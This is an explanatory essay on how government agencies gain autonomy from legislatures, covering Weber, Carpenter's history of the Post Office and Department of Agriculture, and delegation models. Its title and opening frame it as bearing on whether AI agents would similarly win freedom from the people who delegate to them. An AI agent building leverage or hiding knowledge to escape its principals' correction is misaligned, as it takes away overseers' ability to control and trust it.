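# How government agencies gain autonomy through expertise, reputation and mission, and whether AI agents would do the same

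## What does it mean for a government agency to be autonomous?

Bureaucratic autonomy is the sustained ability of a government agency to act on its own wishes while politicians and organized interests who would prefer something else defer to it. The term comes from the study of public administration, where such autonomy is a puzzle because elected legislatures create and fund agencies and can abolish them, yet some agencies have made policy that powerful politicians disliked but left in place. Well-known American examples are the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture in the decades around 1900 and, later, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold. Most of the explanations offered by historians, sociologists and political scientists concern what officials know, what outsiders believe about them and how officials understand their own task. These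 explanations are also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions themselves, because people who delegate work to them must also decide how much to leave to their judgment.

### Principals, delegates and officials

A delegate acts on behalf of another person or body, called the principal. A legislature that assigns work to an agency is the agency's principal, and voters are the legislature's. (Political scientists usually call the delegate an "agent", a word that now also refers to a kind of AI system.) *Bureaucratic Politics* (Brierley, Lowande and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulties in this relationship to hidden actions and hidden information: principals cannot watch everything their delegates do, and delegates know things their principals do not.

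Principals delegate anyway, since they have little choice. Francis Fukuyama argues in *In Defense of the deep state* (2023) that no legislature can specify the thousands of daily decisions that keep a government running, and the people with the best local knowledge tend to be at the bottom of an organization. Suppose a legislature sets up a Food Inspection Office and tells it to inspect meat plants "as often as safety requires". An inspector who has inspected the same plant forty times knows things that no legislator does, such as which drains back up and which foreman cuts corners on Fridays.

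Political appointees and career officials run an office of this sort. Elected politicians choose the appointees, and the United States still fills several thousand national posts this way, most of them high-ranking, according to Brierley and colleagues. Career officials win their posts on merit and stay when administrations change. The classic description of them is in the German sociologist Max Weber's early twentieth-century chapter on bureaucracy, abridged in the anthology *The Anthropology of the State*. Weber sees office as a vocation. In his account, officials complete a long prescribed training, take special examinations, and are appointed by a superior rather than elected. They are loyal to the impersonal purpose of the office, rather than to a person as a vassal was to a lord.

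Weber concluded from this that a political master faces trained officials as a "dilettante" facing the "expert", whether the master is a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or a whole people with the power to hold referendums. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued scornful decrees on the abolition of serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials also protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret where they can, and a poorly informed parliament suits them.

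Weber did not think expertise guaranteed officials power, though. Indispensable people can still be powerless, he pointed out, as slaves were in economies that depended on their labor. Rulers could also limit their officials' power, for example through councils in which experts checked one another. A constitutional king could often control his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because he learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him. Private firms usually knew their own business better than the state did, because they had more to lose from a mistake. By Weber's argument, the Food Inspection Office has an advantage over the legislature and perhaps a disadvantage against the meat packers. But his argument does not explain why some agencies full of experts get their way and others do not.

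### Discretion and autonomy

Discretion is the room for choice that a principal grants to a delegate. A law that tells the Food Inspection Office to visit "as often as safety requires" gives it discretion over the number of visits, and the legislature could take that discretion back by writing a number into the law. An agency wins autonomy rather than being granted it. The Office has shown autonomy when most legislators would prefer a different number of visits from the one it chose but still don't write theirs into the law.

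In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2001) distinguished autonomy from discretion, which he called "only a bare tendril of autonomy." Discretion is part of a kind of contract between politicians and the agency they establish, while autonomy lies outside that contract. The distinction matters partly because legislatures seldom design agencies from nothing. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a 2024 draft, point out that new laws often give new tasks to existing agencies. Officials in those agencies have had years to publish studies, make allies and draft bills, so they help write the terms on which politicians delegate to them. In 1905, for instance, the chief forester Gifford Pinchot got Congress to move the nation's forest reserves into his own department over the objections of the Speaker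 of the House.

Officials in an autonomous agency still cannot do as they please. Carpenter says autonomy lies "less in fiat than in leverage". Politicians keep the formal right to overrule the agency but find reasons not to use it.

Under Carpenter's full definition, which Caughey and colleagues quote, autonomous agencies have political outlooks of their own and follow "sustained patterns of action consistent with their own wishes", which elected authorities, organized interests and courts will neither check nor reverse. Because the patterns must be sustained, a single escape from oversight would not qualify. Carpenter considers three conditions necessary for autonomy.

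An autonomous agency must have goals of its own, which it does not simply take from a party, a president or an interest group. If the Food Inspection Office favors twelve visits a year only because the largest packers do (their small rivals cannot afford the stoppages), the packers are making the policy. An autonomous agency also needs organizational capacity that is hard to find elsewhere. The Food Inspection Office, for example, would need staff who can test a new inspection method, judge whether it works and put it into practice in every plant.

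The third condition is legitimacy with many different groups. Doctors, consumer associations, exporters who fear foreign bans and members of both parties must believe that the office does this job well and that nobody else could. Carpenter stresses both parts of this belief. If a legislature can turn to a good substitute, such as a private certifier, it doesn't have to put up with an agency it dislikes. The agency also needs a broad range of supporters, because if they all belong to one party or industry, it depends on them. When all three conditions hold, which Carpenter thinks is rare, officials can both resist politicians and change what politicians and voters want.

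Merit hiring alone does not make an agency autonomous. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced it to the US civil service, but presidents continued to appoint agency heads, and organized interests could influence agencies through those appointments. Courts and tightly written statutes could also constrain an agency with highly qualified staff. Carpenter traces the independent outlook of particular agencies to more local factors, including each agency's recruitment networks.

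### Rival definitions

Scholars who build mathematical models of politics usually define autonomy more narrowly. They represent policies as points on a line, or in a space with more dimensions, and give each player a most-preferred point. An agency's autonomy is then the size of its "zone of acceptance", the set of policies that its principals will not or cannot overturn.

Suppose that an office sets the number of plant visits a year and only a law passed by both chambers of the legislature can change it. The lower chamber wants 4 visits and the upper chamber wants 10. Any number from 4 to 10 is safe, because the lower chamber would block an increase and the upper chamber would block a cut. An office that wants 9 visits can therefore have 9, but one that wants 15 can get only 10, because both chambers prefer 10 to anything higher and would pass a law to get it. If both chambers want 6 after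 an election, the safe range shrinks to 6 alone, or to a narrow band around 6 if passing a law takes time and effort.

The approach has produced testable predictions, such as that politicians generally delegate more to agencies whose aims resemble their own, and Caughey and colleagues say it has a good deal of empirical support. But it misses a lot about autonomy. The office in the example did nothing to earn its freedom, which came entirely from a disagreement between two chambers. An office controlled by the packers that chose 9 visits would count as exactly as autonomous as one that reached 9 through its own research. Most such models also let principals only accept or veto a policy, though real principals can also delay it, amend it or punish the agency for it, and they tend to assume that officials are competent to carry out whatever they choose.

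Caughey and colleagues are closer to Carpenter but have two objections to his account. The first is that his definition of autonomy includes its causes. A reputation with many different groups may help an agency become autonomous, much as exercise helps a person become strong, but it isn't part of what "autonomous" means. Carpenter's conditions may have been necessary for American agencies around 1900 but wrong for other places and periods.

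Their other complaint is about Carpenter's requirement that an agency's preferences differ from those of politicians and organized interests. Suppose the Food Inspection Office spends five years persuading legislators that twelve visits a year prevent outbreaks, and they eventually agree. On a strict reading, the office has lost its autonomy by using it to persuade them. Carpenter cannot have wanted this, since he emphasizes officials who change politicians' minds.

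The replacement they propose has two parts, and an agency can have more or less of each. The first is independent goal formation, which means that officials must reach their goals by a process that could have led them to disagree with outsiders, whether or not it did. The goals must also be coherent, meaning that people throughout the agency recognize and endorse them. An agency is a collection of people, and without some such agreement it makes little sense to talk about what it wants. The second part is the capacity to act, which requires enough money, staff, legal authority and support, and freedom from outsiders who could veto the agency's plans, reverse its decisions or punish it afterwards. This makes autonomy a property of the agency as a whole, so an office that ignored the legislature but obeyed the packers would not have much of it.

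This seems to be a conceptual improvement, but it is harder to apply, because outsiders can't easily see whether a process could have led somewhere else. The three concede that autonomy may be observable only when an agency and someone else want different things. Anyone reading the historical record therefore still has to look for politicians who would have preferred a different outcome, while remembering that an agency can also get its way by persuasion.

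*Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Bersch and Fukuyama, 2023) instead defines autonomy as the degree of discretion that political principals *should* grant, which makes it a question of good design. This is discretion in the sense used above, since it remains the principal's to give. Their later work distinguishes independence from politicians from discretion under laws and protocols, according to *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). The distinction is useful because the Food Inspection Office might never hear from a politician and still have to follow a long, detailed manual on how to conduct inspections.

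The most useful thing in the 2023 article, for anyone trying to explain deference, is its inventory of five instruments through which politicians both grant autonomy and limit it. *In Defense of the deep state* gives the American versions, as they stood in 2023:

1. Procedures that bind the agency before it acts. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce a new rule in advance and take comments on it.
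2. Review after the agency has acted, in courts or congressional hearings. The Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984 told judges to give some deference to agencies' readings of the law. The Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* in 2024, so courts now have a freer hand than Fukuyama described.
3. Appointment. The president picks the heads of departments, subject to the Senate's consent.
4. Removal. Presidents have had wide latitude to dismiss senior officials since 1789, but procedural rules adopted after the Second World War made it much harder to dismiss ordinary staff.
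5. Ad hoc interventions, such as the use of emergency powers or a presidential pardon.

Control of the budget can strengthen any of these. Other democracies combine the five differently, and some rely on stronger review afterwards instead of detailed procedures beforehand. In a talk reported in CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy* (2025), Fukuyama treated the existence of the five instruments as a sign that American agencies are already tightly managed. That may be true, but their existence alone doesn't prove it. A legislature can have all five and use none of them, either because the agency gives it no cause for complaint or because the drawbacks of using them would be too great.

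### Telling obedience from autonomy

The political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins pointed out in 1991 that a perfectly responsive delegate looks identical to a perfectly autonomous one, because nobody punishes or reverses either of them. The responsive delegate never gives anyone a reason to, and nobody is able to do it to the autonomous one.

An agency's official record can look the same whether it follows a legislator's wishes or its own judgment. Over ten years, a hypothetical Food Inspection Office visits every plant twelve times a year. The legislature never amends the statute or cuts the budget, and it calls the director to two polite hearings. The director may have ordered twelve visits each year after learning, over lunch in January, that the chair of the agriculture committee wanted twelve. Or the staff may have settled on twelve after their own study of outbreaks.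 In that case, the chair would much rather have four, but lets the matter drop, knowing that doctors, exporters and half of the chair's own party would defend the office.

Counting how often an agency is overruled doesn't show whether it is autonomous, because the count can be zero whether the agency acts independently or obeys. Threats are hard to measure for the same reason. If a director complies for fear of a budget cut, nobody has to make the cut. The count can also make an independent agency look less autonomous than an obedient one, since an agency that picks ten fights and loses two is overruled more often than one that picks none.

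Evidence of what each side wanted before the decision would help. Suppose a researcher finds a letter in which the chair asks for four visits, an internal memorandum in which the staff argue for twelve, and inspection logs that stay at twelve for years afterwards. These records rule out simple obedience to the chair. But the chair may only have failed to get a bill through the other chamber, in which case the office owes its freedom to a divided legislature. So the researcher also has to find out whether the office's opponents had enough votes to pass a bill and, if they did, why they didn't pass one.

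Elections offer another test, which political scientists have often used on American agencies. Suppose a new majority that wants four visits takes over. If the office has been following orders, the number of visits should fall toward four within a year or two, but if the office is autonomous, it should stay near twelve. Caughey and colleagues criticize studies of this kind for covering public controversies while overlooking influence or intimidation behind the scenes, and for treating politicians' preferences as if the agency had no part in forming them. For example, the new majority might arrive wanting four visits, hear eighteen months of testimony from the office and its allies, and end up wanting twelve. A researcher who compares the two sides only at the end will find them in agreement and may well conclude that the legislature is in control, even though an office that can change what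 the legislature wants has the deepest kind of autonomy.

It is therefore crucial to know who held a view first and who came round to it later. Voting records and statutes seldom show this, which is a good reason for researchers to use archives. Carpenter collected more than fifty thousand pages of primary documents and data on more than seven thousand civil servants. In the invented case, researchers might find a bill to cap inspections that died in committee, or a budget cut that members withdrew once letters from exporters started to arrive. Either would suggest autonomy. A file of proposals that the staff had abandoned, each with a note that the chair would never stand for it, would suggest obedience, even if the public record showed no conflict.

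When there has been no clash to study, Caughey and colleagues suggest looking at how an agency forms its goals. For the Food Inspection Office, a researcher would ask whether it has its own investigators and several sources of information or relies on what the packers report. Other questions are whether the staff describe the office's purpose in similar terms, whether its leaders have come up through the ranks, and where they go when they leave. The answers would show whether the office could form its own view, but not whether that view would have survived a determined committee chair.

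## Why would politicians defer to an agency they could overrule?

Politicians may let an agency's decision stand because they would make a worse one themselves, or because the agency's supporters would punish them for reversing it. Political scientists have studied the first reason mainly with mathematical models of delegation, while Carpenter's historical work deals more with the second. A small model that includes both helps show how they combine.

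### Deciding alone or delegating

Let a number measure how strict meat inspection turns out to be, with 0 as the result most legislators want. The invented Food Inspection Office wants a stricter result, b. After the legislators pass a law, an unforeseen change, such as a new strain of bacteria or a faster way of slaughtering cattle, makes any given schedule of visits stricter or laxer in practice than they intended. The outcome is therefore the policy plus a shock. The shock averages zero, and its variance, s², measures how large the shocks tend to be. Only the office sees the shock in time to offset it.

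Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wanted, so missing by 3 is nine times as bad as missing by 1. Legislators who decide alone do best by choosing a policy of 0 and accepting the shock. Their average loss is the average squared shock, s². If they delegate, the office observes the shock and chooses a policy of b minus the shock, so the outcome is always b and the legislators lose b². They should delegate when b² is less than s².

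Suppose the shock is +2 or −2 with equal probability, so s² is 4. If the legislators write a fixed number of visits into the law, they know the result will always be off by 2, a loss of 4. Delegating to an office that wants 1 gives them a loss of only 1, so they delegate. Delegating to an office that wants 3 would give them a loss of 9, so they keep the decision and write the fixed number into the law.

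It follows that politicians should delegate more when a subject is hard to predict, and more to people who share their aims. Political scientists call the second prediction the ally principle. Neither prediction depends much on squaring the losses. If losses rose in simple proportion to distance, the legislators in the example would lose 2 by deciding alone and b by delegating, so they would still delegate whenever b was below 2. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion, which the squares represent. Many more depend on the assumption that every policy is equally uncertain. That assumption is doubtful, since legislators may know quite well what last year's schedule of visits will do and very little about a new one.

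Real legislatures can also delegate with limits. McCann and Shipan found that more than 99 percent of major US laws enacted from 1947 to 2016 delegate something to an agency, so the practical question is usually how much to delegate. Limited discretion can work better than full discretion or none. Suppose the office wants an outcome of 1 and the law allows it any policy from −2 to 2. When the shock is −2, the office would prefer a policy of 3 but can only go up to 2, so the outcome is 0, which is what the legislators want. When the shock is +2, the office chooses −1 and the outcome is 1. The legislators' average loss is 0.5, compared with 1 under full delegation and 4 if they decide alone.

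The evidence for the ally principle is mixed, according to a review in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010). Researchers have no good measure of what agencies want, so they usually test whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress did so in important laws after the Second World War. Craig Volden found no such pattern in state welfare laws from 1935 to 1996.

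### The price of overruling

Now suppose the office already has the job, and doctors, exporters and half of the majority party trust it. Legislators who take the decision back have to fight these groups and may lose votes or donations. Let k stand for that political damage. The legislators' total loss from overruling the office is now s² + k, so they defer as long as b² is less than s² + k.

With s² = 4, b = 3 and k = 6, the legislators lose 9 by deferring and 10 by overruling, so they defer. Without k, they would lose only 4 by deciding the policy themselves, so they would never have delegated it. The numbers are only an illustration, but Pinchot's opponents in Congress were in a similar position after 1905. He charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that, according to Carpenter, the act giving him the forests had never provided for. His opponents protested angrily but could do little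 about it.

Legislators can end up in this position even if their original decision to delegate was not a mistake. They may have delegated to an office whose staff wanted 1 and which had few allies. Over the next twenty years, the staff came to want 3 and the office gained many more allies. Legislators who foresee this have a reason to delegate less in the first place.

A good reputation raises both s² and k, at least as politicians see them. It raises k because people who believe in an agency will defend it. Carpenter argues that ignoring an agency's ideas hurts politicians when a broad coalition supports the agency. It raises s² in politicians' eyes because, if they think that inspection is full of traps that only the office can spot, they expect to do badly without it, whether or not they are right. Suppose the true s² is 1 but they believe it is 4. They would lose 7 by overruling the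 office, which is less than the 9 they lose by deferring, but they expect to lose 10 and so leave the office alone. Weber's officials, who kept their knowledge secret where they could, would have benefited from this sort of error. Carpenter found, however, that the strong reputations he studied rested on real ability, so a bluff may be hard to keep up for long.

The model also helps explain why Carpenter insists that an autonomous agency must be hard to replace. Suppose a private certifier can see the same shocks and wants 1. Legislators can now hire the certifier, at a loss of 1, instead of deciding in ignorance, at a loss of 4. Even with k still at 6, their total loss from switching is only 7, so they replace the office.

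*A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* (Ellison, 1995) draws on Francis Rourke's earlier work to name much the same two sources of agency power, expertise and the support of constituencies. It adds leadership and the staff's enthusiasm for their mission, which affect how well an agency uses the other two. Rourke also warned that there was no common unit for comparing sources of power. That is a fair objection to the sum s² + k, which adds ignorance about bacteria to the anger of exporters as if both were measured in the same unit.

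Legislators will overrule even a respected office if it goes too far. If s² + k is 10, they will tolerate outcomes up to about 3.16, the square root of 10. An office that wants 5 does better to settle for 3.1 than to insist on 5 and provoke them.

The office's freedom also depends on legislators being unable to infer what it knows from the policy it chooses. If they know that it wants an outcome of 3 and see it choose a policy of 1, they can work out that the shock is 2. They could then set a policy of −2 themselves and get exactly the outcome they want. Their only loss would be k, which is 6, compared with 9 if they deferred, so they would overrule the office.

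Jo's own model covers this fully informed case, in which a politically appointed agency head oversees a career subordinate. The head incurs a fixed penalty for changing the subordinate's choice, so the subordinate picks the outcome he or she likes best among those the head won't bother to change. If the head's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one he or she wants, and the penalty is 6, the head tolerates any outcome within about 2.45 of the preferred one. A new head with somewhat different views may therefore change nothing, which could help explain why some policies survive several changes of government.

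Jo's model also produces an exception to the ally principle, in which legislators can get what they want by choosing an agency head who disagrees with them. Suppose the legislators want 0 and the career staff want 4. A head who also wants 0 will tolerate anything up to 2.45, so the staff will deliver 2.45. A head who wants −2.45 will tolerate nothing above 0, so the staff will deliver 0, exactly what the legislators want.

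### Formal and real authority

The legislators in these examples know roughly what the office is doing and decide whether to stop it. But overseers often approve a proposal without knowing what they would have chosen if they had studied the matter. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyzed this situation, mostly with companies in mind. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

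In their model, a principal and a delegate must choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects all look alike at first, and some would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. Each can try to find out which project is which. A principal who succeeds picks her own favorite, whatever the delegate proposes. If only the delegate succeeds, the principal approves the delegate's proposal, because on average it is better than doing nothing. The delegate then has real authority without formal authority.

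Suppose a committee chair understands the choices in 20 cases out of 100, and the Food Inspection Office understands them half the time. The chair decides those 20 cases. The office effectively decides 40 of the other 80, and in the last 40 nobody knows enough to act. The office therefore controls twice as many decisions as the chair, even though the chair signs all of them.

The chair could study harder, but checking takes time and gives the staff less reason to investigate. If the chair is likely to know enough to overrule them, their findings will seldom affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal can benefit from supervising too many people, since an overloaded principal cannot interfere much and the delegates know it. Urgency can also increase the delegates' real authority, because a principal with little time makes only a cursory check. Having several principals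 can do the same if each leaves the checking to the others, although principals who disagree among themselves may check more. Overload, urgency and divided oversight are all common in legislatures.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who lets the delegate start a project and can stop it later only at a large loss. The principal then steps in only when a lot is at stake. Their political example is a president, whom legislators can remove only by impeachment. This part of their analysis is the closest to k, though in a company the loss may just come from undoing work, whereas k comes from the agency's supporters.

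The office has this kind of real authority only if its aims are not too far from the chair's. A chair who expected the office's proposals to do more harm than good would stop approving them unread. When their aims differ enough, the office also does better to hold back early findings, because a better-informed chair will overrule it more often. The chair may then learn more by giving up the right to decide.

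But a legislature can't give up that right for good, because it can repeal its own laws. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) make the same point about firms in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so any delegation is informal. So an official who spends years learning a job relies on politicians not to take back the discretion that makes the learning worthwhile.

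### Why officials become experts

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why officials would take the risk of acquiring expertise. Much of what an official learns, such as the details of a policy or an agency's record system, is worth far less in any other job. After an inspector has spent years learning it, the legislature may dismiss her or make her use her knowledge for a policy she opposes. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and people who expect it may never acquire the expertise.

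Gailmard and Patty divide officials into "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about pay and effort. The legislature first decides how much discretion to give a new official. The official decides whether to become an expert, makes policy within the legislature's limits, and then stays for a second period or leaves for a better-paid job. If an expert stays, the legislature can reward them with more discretion but not with more money.

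Suppose, for example, that becoming an expert takes an inspector 4 units of effort, and that using the expertise to shape policy is worth 3 units to a zealot in each period. Staying for the second period means giving up 1 unit of pay. A zealot who expects to lose the job after one period would put in 4 units to gain 3, so he doesn't become an expert. One who is certain of keeping the job gains 3 in the first period and 2 in the second, after subtracting the lost pay, so the total of 5 justifies the effort. A zealot therefore needs a better than even chance of keeping the job for expertise to be worthwhile. If the legislature takes away the discretion, the gains disappear and even a zealot with complete job security learns nothing. Slackers never gain anything from shaping policy, so they don't become experts and they leave when better pay is available.

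The full model has only two possible results. In one, the legislature grants no discretion, nobody becomes an expert and everybody leaves after the first period. In the other, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", zealots become experts and try to stay, and the legislature gives them discretion. The model therefore rules out a body of experts with no stake in policy who carry out whatever politicians decide, which is what civil service reformers had hoped for.

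This limits what legislators can achieve by following the ally principle. In the simple model, b and the office's knowledge were fixed from the start, and legislators wanted an expert office with b as close to 0 as possible. But if only people with strong views of their own become experts, legislators may have to accept some disagreement to get expertise. Job security matters too, because in Gailmard and Patty's model weaker tenure means less expertise, which gives legislators less reason to grant discretion. They point out that the Pendleton Act did not itself establish secure tenure, which came through a series of presidential orders in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

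The result depends on some strong assumptions. Government must pay less than the alternatives and be unable to reward expertise directly with money. Zealots must also disagree with the legislature about policy, because otherwise they would be both expert and obedient. Gailmard and Patty regard perfect agreement as exceptional, which seems reasonable for an environmental or safety agency whose staff chose the work because they care about it. Legislators do better with clerks who have no discretion, even if that means less expertise, when a task involves few surprises or the expert officials' views are extreme.

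### Agencies that exist before their tasks

Carpenter (2002), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, objects that every model of delegation in political science assumed that legislators created an agency and delegated to it at the same time. Carpenter cites Epstein and O'Halloran's data on laws from 1947 to 1992, in which existing agencies received 79 percent of the delegations and newly created agencies received 21 percent.

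The order of events matters because an existing agency can lobby over the terms of its next task. Suppose the office wants 3 and has persuaded the legislators to want 1.5 before they vote. They would now lose 2.25 by delegating, the square of the remaining distance, and 4 by deciding alone. They delegate willingly, and k doesn't affect their choice. The vote fits the ally principle, but only because the office had brought the legislators' aims closer to its own.

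Modelers have a general answer. According to Caughey and colleagues, Kiewiet and McCubbins argued that any freedom a delegate has comes from the contract, because the principal sets the rules. This is hard to refute while the legislature can still change the law. But it explains little about why some agencies are stronger than others, since the legislature had that right over all of them.

It is better to add the missing politics to the models. In Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, officials can exceed the limits of a law at some loss to themselves, and the legislature can pay for its own investigation before it delegates. Gailmard and Patty also explain where officials' expertise comes from and which officials stay to use it. They conclude that politicians face "an agency problem they themselves designed", meaning that the legislature's own choices produced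 the experts who now disagree with it. They add that their results do not require the legislature to move first.

This answers part of Carpenter's objection. But the legislature in Gailmard and Patty's model always prefers a policy of 0, so officials can't change its preference, and they have no allies who could make overruling them harder. Some political scientists also think the theory has become too narrow. *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), a review of this literature, calls the theory's progress astonishing but argues that its standard form neglects fundamental aspects of bureaucracy.

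Adding k lets the model account for the agency's supporters, but nobody can observe k directly. If researchers infer that k must have been high because Congress left the agency alone, no case can ever count against the model. They need evidence of k from before the decision, such as which groups had already promised to defend the agency and how many votes those groups could influence. Comparing the agency with another that had similar legal powers but fewer supporters would also help.

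## Why did the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gain autonomy when Interior did not?

In the early twentieth century the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture both made policy that leading politicians opposed. The Department of the Interior answered to the same presidents and Congresses and mostly did as they wished. Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* compares the three departments from 1862 to 1928. The comparison is a good test of whether supporters protect an agency, because Interior had at least as much formal authority as the other two.

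### Three departments under the same Congress

Carpenter chose departments that were at least a generation old by 1900 and that did not split or merge during the period. He left out the military and the State Department because presidents have more constitutional authority in foreign affairs, which would have made the comparison harder to interpret. Most earlier historians relied on laws, roll-call votes, presidential biographies and court decisions. Carpenter used archival documents and personnel data to follow what officials did before Congress voted.

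The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture had little in common. Agriculture was the government's leading scientific agency and one of its smallest departments. The Post Office had few scientists and, as Carpenter pointed out in *State Building through Reputation Building* (2000), employed far more Americans than any other agency in peacetime. Agriculture officially represented farmers, while most postal employees worked in cities and the Post Office's keenest lobbyists were moral reformers, merchants and railroads. Interior had strong ties to the rural West, which should have won it the favor of farm interests. Size, science and rural support therefore do not easily explain the outcome.

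Carpenter concludes that only the growing legitimacy of the Post Office and Agriculture can explain why they gained autonomy and Interior did not. Three departments are limited evidence for such a strong claim, since they must also have differed in other ways, including whether they were lucky enough to have a talented bureau chief. Changes over time are better evidence. Congress balked at several postal proposals in the early 1890s but accepted them within twenty years, and the national forests changed managers in 1905.

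Merit hiring doesn't explain the difference either, in Carpenter's view. Presidents extended the Pendleton Act of 1883 step by step and finished enforcing it only between 1908 and 1920, after Agriculture had won its greatest victories. The reform did make post offices work better. *Strengthening State Capacity*, a statistical study of more than 2,700 cities from 1875 to 1905, found that offices under the merit system made fewer delivery errors, handled more mail per worker and had lower unit costs, and that fewer of their employees left. Merit hiring helped build the organizational capacity that Carpenter considers necessary for autonomy, but an efficient post office may still do exactly what Congress tells it to do.

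Legal independence was not enough either. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate railroads, and many historians have treated it as the great achievement of American state-building in that period. It was supposed to be expert and free of party control. In 1913 Congress asked it to value the railroads' assets, a job that politicians expected to take ten years. The commission did not have even crude estimates until 1933. In 1920 Congress also told it to plan how the railroads should merge. The commission took nine years to adopt a plan, and every year from 1926 to 1928 it asked Congress to take the task away.

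### Two victories for the Department of Agriculture

The successful officials Carpenter describes usually began with a small program and publicized its results. They then won support from groups that had little else in common, and used that support to get a law through Congress. The law gave them more discretion, which they could use to start something new.

Gifford Pinchot headed the forestry bureau in the Department of Agriculture, but Interior controlled the nation's forest reserves. Pinchot wanted to take them over, charge their users fees and restrict grazing. Two years before he succeeded, Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, denounced the plan on the House floor and called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud." Members of the House Public Lands Committee applauded and voted with him.

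Pinchot asked his friends in scientific and professional circles for help and publicized the bureau's work on a huge scale. Much of the press came to believe that nobody else in the country knew as much about forestry. His allies eventually included the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, the Audubon Society, the National Board of Trade and organizations of western ranchers. By 1905 several pivotal committee members who had voted with Cannon had changed sides, and Congress transferred the forests.

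This is an unusually good case because the committee members' earlier votes show what they wanted before Pinchot's campaign, so he can't simply have been carrying out their wishes. He also wasn't obeying Cannon, the most powerful man in the House, who was furious about the transfer. But most of Congress voted for it, so only Cannon and his remaining allies were deferring to something they opposed.

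The alliance was also temporary. Carpenter says its members had little in common before or after 1905, and ranchers soon had to pay Pinchot's new fees. In later disputes, the bureau's standing with the public seems to have protected him more than the original coalition did. The bureau mailed the public more than nine million circulars a year. One politician complained that Congress normally found out what people wanted and then legislated, and that Pinchot did the reverse. The bureau, renamed the Forest Service, later became a standard example of an agency with a strong mission.

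Harvey Wiley, who ran Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, had a larger and longer-lasting coalition. He campaigned for twenty years for a national law against impure food and drugs. Congress rejected his bill in the late 1890s and again in the early 1900s, and Cannon was among its opponents. Wiley and his staff sent Congress large amounts of data from their studies and lectured around the country, and by 1905 "Dr. Wiley" was a household name.

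More than a hundred organizations supported the bill, while Cannon's side lost its allies one by one. The supporters included groups that could judge Wiley's science, such as the American Medical Association and the chemists' association, and groups that could reach voters, such as the Women's Christian Temperance Union and the Grange, which organized farmers. Carpenter says that Wiley and his colleagues wrote the act that Congress passed in 1906, to which the FDA's authority traces back.

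After the act passed, the same organizations fought off attempts to restrict the department's work. This fits the theory of autonomy better than the forest transfer does, because the groups that helped pass the law then made it harder for politicians to take back the discretion it granted. Congress had several chances to adopt Wiley's policy before he had a national following and declined each time. The rejections don't prove that the following made the difference, since other things may have changed by 1906, but they show that the bureau held its view long before most legislators did.

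### The Post Office

The Post Office started with a much worse reputation. *From Patronage to Policy* (Carpenter, 1999), a study of post offices in Iowa, reports that the department ran an operating surplus in 1883 and not again for three decades. By 1885 it was losing 17 cents on every dollar of revenue. John Wanamaker, a department-store owner who became postmaster general in 1889, proposed a government telegraph, a parcel service, free mail delivery to farms and seven other reforms. Members of Congress and newspapers objected that a department with such a deficit should not take on more work.

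A group of reformers inside the Post Office Department set out to reduce its deficit. Many came from the Railway Mail Service, a close-knit branch whose members despised the slack habits of local postmasters. The reformers sent inspectors to check accounts, working hours and contracts. The number of inspectors grew from about 100 in 1897 to more than 300 by 1909. In Iowa's 36 larger post offices, delivery costs fell from 23 percent of revenue in 1896 to 19 percent in 1910. The department's nationwide deficit fell from 13.1 percent of revenue in 1897 to 2.3 percent in 1910.

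Carpenter tried to find out whether the inspectors were responsible. His statistical analysis of the Iowa offices found that an office's annual costs were $93 lower for each additional percentage point of inspectors trained in the Railway Mail Service. But the measure seems to describe Iowa's inspectors as a group, so other statewide changes in those years could have produced the same result. Carpenter says that definitive evidence of the cause is impossible to obtain. The savings are well documented, however, and they removed the main objection to new postal services.

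The Post Office also had a source of support unrelated to its accounts. Anthony Comstock, a postal inspector, led a campaign against pornography in the mail. Postal officials were the main force behind the "Comstock" law of 1873 and a law of 1890 against lotteries. Comstock's supporters included prohibitionists, wealthy members of societies for the suppression of vice, and doctors who opposed abortion. With their help, he got Congress to extend his powers several times.

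After 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn those powers against their political opponents, and postal officials refused. Carpenter tells this episode only briefly in the book's introduction, but it is one of the clearest signs of autonomy in his account because the officials defied their own superiors. It also shows that a valuable reputation need not be scientific. Many Americans trusted the Post Office to protect their families' morals, and the department used that trust to build a police force.

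Carpenter treats postal savings banks (1910) and parcel post (1912) as further successes for postal officials. The Post Office promoted the banks as a safe place for the savings of poorer people, especially European immigrants who distrusted private banks. It allied with welfare reformers, journalists and farm groups against bankers who wanted to limit its discretion. For parcel post, Congress gave the postmaster general unprecedented authority over prices.

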